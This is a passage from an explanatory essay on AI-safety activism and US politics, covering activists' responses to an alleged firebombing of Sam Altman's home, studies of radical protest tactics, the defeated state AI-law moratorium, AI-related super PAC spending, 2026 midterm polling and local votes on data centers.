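The organisations immediately tried to distance themselves from the attack. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Many people outside the field were less disapproving. Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about the firebomb and offering to pay the attacker's bail. These comments don't show how common that reaction was, but they suggest that some public anger at AI executives has little to do with AI safety researchers.

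An organisation has a harder time distancing itself from its own employee. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories and burning them down. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they knew the risk. Dropping him quickly probably limited the damage, but opponents can still point out that the organisation behind the experts' statement chose him to speak to the public.

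Officials handled the firebombing mainly as a crime. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said prosecutors would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had wanted to change public policy. That could lead law enforcement to look more closely at the forums he used, even if their moderators did nothing wrong.

Politicians and company leaders were still willing to take up the subject after the attack. Five months later, dozens of British MPs and peers backed a ban on superintelligence, Altman himself agreed that AI development should slow down, and most Americans in a Reuters poll thought a slowdown would be good. But the summer's hacking incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came in between, so the campaigners may have lost some support in April and won it back for other reasons. To isolate the effect of an attack, a pollster would have to question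 the same people shortly before and after it, which is hard to arrange because attacks are unexpected.

### Do confrontational activists help moderates?

A confrontational protest group may make a moderate one look reasonable by contrast, or it may make people think worse of both. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and a preregistered one about the climate.

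Participants first read about an activist group with either moderate or radical aims and either moderate or radical tactics. The climate group with radical aims, for example, wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches (moderate tactics) or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars (radical tactics). Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The table shows average support for that second group.

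| First group's aims and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Overall, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second, and Republicans and Democrats reacted alike. Radical aims had no clear effect on support. The second group gained much less support than the radicals lost. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the first group by about one point and raised support for the second by about a quarter of a point.

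These results don't quite fit Elmore's theory that outside pressure makes polite reformers more persuasive. PauseAI combines a radical aim with lawful tactics, and in the experiments a group like that neither helped nor hurt moderates much. Stop AI is more like the group in the last row. The gain from radical tactics was smaller there than for a group with moderate aims, though the difference could be due to chance.

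Social Change Lab looked for the same effect during a real protest. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The pollster YouGov surveyed people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. The lab published these results itself, and a journal article followed in 2024.

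A United Nations climate summit overlapped with the blockade, and following climate news that week might have made people both more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer towards Friends of the Earth. The lab replies that a general interest in the climate should also have raised support for climate policies, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated only with support for Friends of the Earth, not with support for those policies. As awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, support for climate policies tended to rise among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and fall among those who didn't, but this sign of polarization was too weak to rule out chance.

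The largest experiment had more discouraging results. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French people either no protest or one of four, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. The extreme protests also did not increase support for a more moderate group.

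Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 British adults. Both found that disruptive protests turned people against the activists, but neither found evidence of harm to the wider cause. I give the French result more weight on harm to the cause, because a sample of 8,001 can reveal a small loss of support that a sample of a few hundred would not.

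Disruption can still put a subject on the agenda. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, which combined surveys with an analysis of news coverage, found that Just Stop Oil had become highly visible in the media. It also concluded that the group's protests had pushed politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences without turning the public against cutting emissions.

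Social Change Lab makes a stronger claim about Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won real changes in policy. The public disliked the blockades, and Insulate Britain said it had failed. The lab's evidence is a history of one campaign, with no comparison case, and British gas prices were rising sharply at the time, which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway.

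### Can the public tell AI groups apart?

Simpson and colleagues think moderates are more likely to benefit if they openly distance themselves from the radicals, and more likely to suffer if opponents convince the public that the two are one group. They warn that their method favoured finding a benefit, because participants read about both groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a violent activist and a safety researcher two months apart may remember only that both were afraid of AI.

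PauseAI has taken most of the steps this research supports. It removed the people who wanted to break the law, and it condemned the attack without qualification. But its name is easily confused with Stop AI's, both of Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and Stop AI joined the march at which Elmore and Soares spoke. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, also organised the open letters of 2015 and 2023 that many prominent researchers signed. An opponent can truthfully link a respected professor to PauseAI through the institute, and PauseAI to Stop AI through Stop AI's founders. Leicht had this kind of overlap in mind when he doubted that confrontational activists would help AI's moderates.

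Moderate AI groups are also less familiar to the public than Friends of the Earth. At least 87% of the British people surveyed had heard of Just Stop Oil even before the blockade, so most of them could compare the two groups. Probably few Americans could say how the Center for AI Safety differs from Stop AI, and people can't prefer a moderate group they haven't heard of.

None of these studies tested anything as serious as trying to kill someone at home. The evidence from past movements on less extreme violence is mixed. European campaigners won against GM food even though some destroyed field trials, but the French anti-nuclear movement never fully recovered from the violence at Malville. A sensible guess is that peaceful protest about AI does researchers little harm, and that an attack by someone with a real position in a campaign group would hurt them far more than Moreno-Gama's alleged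 attack did.

### Giving people something else to do

PauseAI argues that the world would be more dangerous without organised movements, because frightened people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Transformer adds that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without causing the wave of attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

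Moreno-Gama's case doesn't fit this reply well. He had found both groups' forums, and their moderators had told him that violence was unacceptable, but he allegedly attacked Altman's house anyway. Kirchner was much more involved, having helped found a protest group, and he still allegedly came to threaten murder. But nobody can count the people who felt desperate about AI and marched or wrote to Congress instead of hurting someone.

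Keeping campaigners quiet also wouldn't stop people who might become violent from hearing about extinction. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement about it, and other company leaders have repeated the warning. Organised groups can at least tell a frightened person what to do about it, and their moderators may notice when someone starts asking about violence. When Moreno-Gama did so, Stop AI's moderators gave him the right answer, but he stopped posting and they could no longer see what he was planning.

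## The American fight over state AI laws and the 2026 midterm elections

The midterm elections of November 2026 are the largest test so far of how public pressure affects AI policy. Marches about AI have been small, but tens of millions of Americans voted in the midterms, after a campaign in which many candidates attacked AI companies and their data centers, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI. The fight had begun a year and a half earlier, over whether states could regulate AI at all.

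### The ban that 99 senators rejected

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so several states wrote their own. In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a clause in President Trump's budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the clause as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also supported it.

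State officials led much of the opposition. More than 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter warning that the ban would remove protections against deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination, as StateScoop reports. Forty state attorneys general called the proposal "irresponsible". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Unions, faith groups, conservative commentators and more than 100 consumer and child advocacy groups also opposed the ban, according to Axios (2025).

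Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had proposed the ban, tried to save it by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared it would override state laws on children's safety and privacy. Inside Privacy reports that the deal would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn then backed out, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

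The ban had more support among senators than the margin suggests. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, according to PBS. He had an interest in saying so, but at least one senator who wanted the ban, Cruz himself, voted with the majority once it was lost. Cruz also blamed "radical left-wing groups" for the defeat and did not mention the Republican governors, an early attempt to make state AI laws look like a left-wing cause.

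Leicht credits the result partly to opposition that looked genuine rather than organised by donors. Supporters of public outreach can answer that the companies had the support of the White House and the best lobbyists, and lost because so many people objected in public. Both have a point. The opposition was public, but most of it came from officials and established organisations that deal with Congress regularly, and the officials were defending their own powers. The opponents talked mainly about children, fraud and discrimination, so the vote is little evidence of how a campaign about extinction would do. They also never had to agree on what an AI law should say, which would have been much harder for the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress.

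In December 2025 Trump tried another route, signing an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) say in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that this "neutered" the states. That is too strong, because an executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a long lawsuit or the loss of federal money could still deter a state from regulating AI.

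### Money from both sides of the industry

Investors and AI executives had already started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its main donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network copied a group that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the method as building up a very large fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome rules and spreading money among allies in both parties.

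Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favour regulation. By the summer of 2026 its non-profit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, worked mainly to defeat candidates they considered too friendly to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance got money from technology workers and teachers' unions, and a former aide to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helped lead Tomorrow Together.

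The two big networks disagree less than their ads suggest. According to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, both accept some safety rules and want to protect children online. They differ most over whether one national standard should override state laws. Much of the money on both sides came from people who build or invest in AI, which gave opponents of regulation another chance to describe safety rules as one company's business strategy.

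*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide based on federal election filings, reports that by 6 November groups favouring regulation had spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side $27.9 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives higher totals of more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Part of the difference is probably that federal filings leave out races for state office, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. On either count, advocates of regulation outspent their opponents. That weakens the old argument that they can compete with the companies only in public politics, although they outspent their opponents largely because one company funded them.

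Very little of this spending was public outreach about AI risk. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that a library of election advertisements from AI-funded groups had catalogued more than 175 by August 2026, and that researchers said most of them did not discuss AI. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate as a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The groups were mostly trying to make politicians grateful or afraid, which is more like lobbying than like publishing a popular book or holding a march.

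Both networks fought hard in only one race, a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator and well-known advocate of regulation who had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. The industry's money contributed to his narrow loss. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supports a pause in building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports.

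Nathan Calvin of the youth group Encode, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the industry attacked him. The $15 million spent in support of Bores must also have helped him. The attack still hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give the network another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

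### What each group won

The table combines Gage's results with NDTV Profit's counts of winning candidates.

| Group | Main aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A light national standard that overrides state laws | 41 of 48 candidates elected, but lost all three competitive general-election races it chose |
| Public First | Binding rules for leading AI companies, with support from both parties | 10 of 17 candidates elected, mostly Democrats |
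| Tomorrow Together | Defeat allies of the AI industry | All 6 targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Make AI money a political liability | All 5 targets lost |

Leading the Future has backed more winners, mainly because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Its worst defeat came in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a new super PAC close to the network spent $4.8 million trying to save the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

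The two smaller groups' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so their eleven victories involved ten candidates, nine of whom were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party.

The two biggest networks had largely withdrawn by then. According to an Intercept analysis published days before the election and cited by HR NEWS, they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The November results are therefore weak evidence of how much influence they could have bought by spending heavily to the end.

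### A wave with other causes

Democrats won both houses of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that the election was largely a referendum on Trump. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration policy had gone too far and his decision to attack Iran had been wrong. Republicans won only 38% of independents, their worst result since at least 1998, according to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big* (2026). A Republican who took AI money and lost could easily have lost without taking it.

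Some Democrats campaigned hard against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" in an advertisement and beat him by about five points, as Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for an immediate halt to building data centers and defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Both states had voted for Trump two years earlier, but Democrats gained in many such places.

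Comparing Democrats with one another should remove some of the wave's effect. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that Democratic candidates for governor who didn't support data center bans performed better than those who did, according to The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026). He has an interest in that result, and it may also reflect where the candidates were running, since a Democrat would expect a closer race in Texas than in a state the party usually wins. A fairer test would compare each candidate with other Democrats on the same ballot.

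The local votes on data centers are better evidence because they had no party label. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. Other counts are slightly higher because they include different measures. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for limits, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

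More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and about half of them were in Ohio, so voters in these places were probably angrier about data centers than those in the average town. But the results agree with national polls. According to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data center for Meta, including the mayor.

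### Why polls gave 56% and 1%

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence on their choice. A week later Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI had come last in his firm's survey, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote.

The two figures can both be right, because a voter could call several issues major in the exit poll, whereas Cygnal's figure seems to record the issue that mattered most. Someone who voted mainly on grocery prices but was also angry about a data center would count towards the 56% but not the 1%. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that even in NBC's polling, several other issues mattered to more people, including the cost of living and corruption. NBC also asked about AI and data centers together, so its figure includes both people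 worried about extinction and people worried about electricity bills.

Other pollsters' results fall between these two or close to Cygnal's. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of sixteen issues. In a September New York Times and Siena poll, only 11 of more than 1,500 voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*.

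A politician can still get into trouble over an issue that few voters put first. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centers nearby, while 8% like such leaders. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. Under Culpepper's account of quiet politics, that change should reduce the companies' influence.

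But voters who rank AI eleventh are unlikely to read an AI bill closely. They may reward a lawmaker for doing something about AI without finding out whether the law would prevent a disaster. This kind of public attention makes it harder for companies to block every rule, but they can still do a lot to weaken the details.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the percentage in each party who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

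| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 |

Most of the change in concern since 2023 came from people with the strongest party loyalties. Concern rose 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell 14 among conservative Republicans, while it barely changed among moderates in both parties. This is the pattern we would expect if polarization were starting.

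Pew ran its 2026 survey in June, before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the other warnings of that autumn, so those events can't have caused the reversal. Trump's support for the industry is a more likely cause, since he had spent the previous year promoting AI and trying to stop state laws. Democratic leaders gave a much weaker signal. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, who led the party in the House, avoided taking a position on blocking state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Democrats may have been reacting against Trump, as Republicans seem to have reacted against Democratic leaders on climate change. But Republican concern had started to fall in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his policies can't explain all of the decline.

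The partisan gaps are larger on some other questions. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These gaps are serious but much smaller than the 54-point gap over whether global warming has begun.

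Voters also did not clearly favor either party on AI. In the Times and Siena poll, 42% trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% trusted Democrats more, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). El País notes that 82% of voters could name a party they thought was better on AI, compared with 97% on immigration. In November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

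Public First had tried to keep the issue from becoming partisan by supporting candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won, but Gage lists four of its Republicans who lost and only one, the Nebraska senator Pete Ricketts, who won. Republicans lost almost all the close races, so this doesn't show that voters punished them for wanting AI rules. In one Florida district, a Republican with Public First's support lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary. The losses do mean that fewer Republicans in the next Congress will owe their seats to groups that favour AI safety laws.

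Party leaders have become much more vocal about AI since the summer. Trump, who had already dismissed the warnings about AI, relied on technology leaders to regulate themselves under a "constitution" they signed at the White House. On election night, the Georgia Democrat Jon Ossoff told supporters that technology executives were building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Massachusetts senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas, and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". If Democratic committees spend two years attacking AI executives while Trump defends them, the parties' voters will probably move further apart on AI, whatever safety campaigners do.

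### Limits on data centers

Voters who restricted data centers were mostly concerned about local effects. In Ohio, they told reporters about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's AI company. General distrust of AI also played some part, and 18% of people who opposed data centers in the Times and Siena poll gave it as their reason.

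These are sensible reasons for a town to refuse a building, but they have little to do with the dangers that AI researchers describe. The new limits don't require any company to test a model, report an accident or admit an auditor. An AI system that could escape human control would be equally dangerous whether it was trained in Ohio or Malaysia.

The limits may not reduce construction much either. Many cover only projects that use more than about 25 megawatts, or last only a few months, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (Tom's Hardware) reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed just three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. According to National Law Review, owners of finished or fully approved sites may even profit because they will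 face fewer new competitors.

Some construction may move abroad. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, points to a $15 billion expansion that Google announced in Malaysia. This is weak evidence, because Google could have had other reasons. But if companies did move their largest projects overseas, American regulators would find it harder to inspect them, and blocking a project locally could leave the world slightly less safe.

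At the current scale, local refusals of data centers mostly change where AI companies build and what they pay. A supporter of a pause might reply that these companies need so much electricity that enough refusals would eventually slow them down. That could happen if the bans became national. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a nationwide ban, and campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment against large data centers.

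About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which suggests that voters do care about the larger danger. But a town can't usefully vote on how OpenAI tests its models, while it can vote on a building permit, so people used the power they had, and some campaigners encouraged them to. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), summarising an investigation by Politico, attributes the regulation side's success to translating the fear of extinction into concern about jobs, children and data centers. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election cycle.

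Leicht predicted something close to this when he said that other causes would take over a popular movement. A candidate could win in 2026 by attacking data centers without promising anything about dangerous models. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that anger over everyday harms would lead to broader safety rules, but the local votes so far offer little evidence of that.

### Politicians who changed position

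Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, is the best example of a politician coming to support a law on catastrophic AI risk. In September 2024 he vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes and hire outside auditors. Large technology companies had opposed the bill. Newsom then asked a group of academic experts for advice, and a year later signed a narrower bill, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employee whistleblowers.

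Wiener's second version left out the audits and other duties that companies disliked, so the bill changed at least as much as Newsom's mind did. It also became law before most of the 2026 backlash, so voters' anger about data centers can't explain why Newsom signed it. Still, the sequence suggests that a loud public fight need not ruin policymaking on a technical subject. The first bill forced Newsom to deal with catastrophic risk, and experts then helped him find a version he would sign.

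Republicans also changed their positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. In Texas, Abbott became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached, as did Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, told Newsweek that he took this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen either governor's private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, which suggests that their positions on data centers mattered less than their parties.

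Cruz may have changed his position the most. In September 2026, fourteen months after he tried to stop states from regulating AI, he was negotiating a federal safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. IAPP reports that OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. These talks followed the summer's hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation, when the public was paying much more attention to dangerous AI. But Cruz may still have wanted to stop state regulation, because a national law is also the obvious way to override state laws. The country still had no federal AI framework when it voted in November.

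The election did send some people with relevant experience to Congress. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help, but they can't introduce federal bills until they take office in January 2027. Representative Valerie Foushee, another Democrat with Public First's support, has promised federal "transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for AI that generates text and images. Such standards are closer to what safety researchers want than a limit on data centers is, but they are much harder to pass. Opponents in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed, and Trump could veto any that pass, so Democrats will need Republican votes to pass any safety law before 2029.
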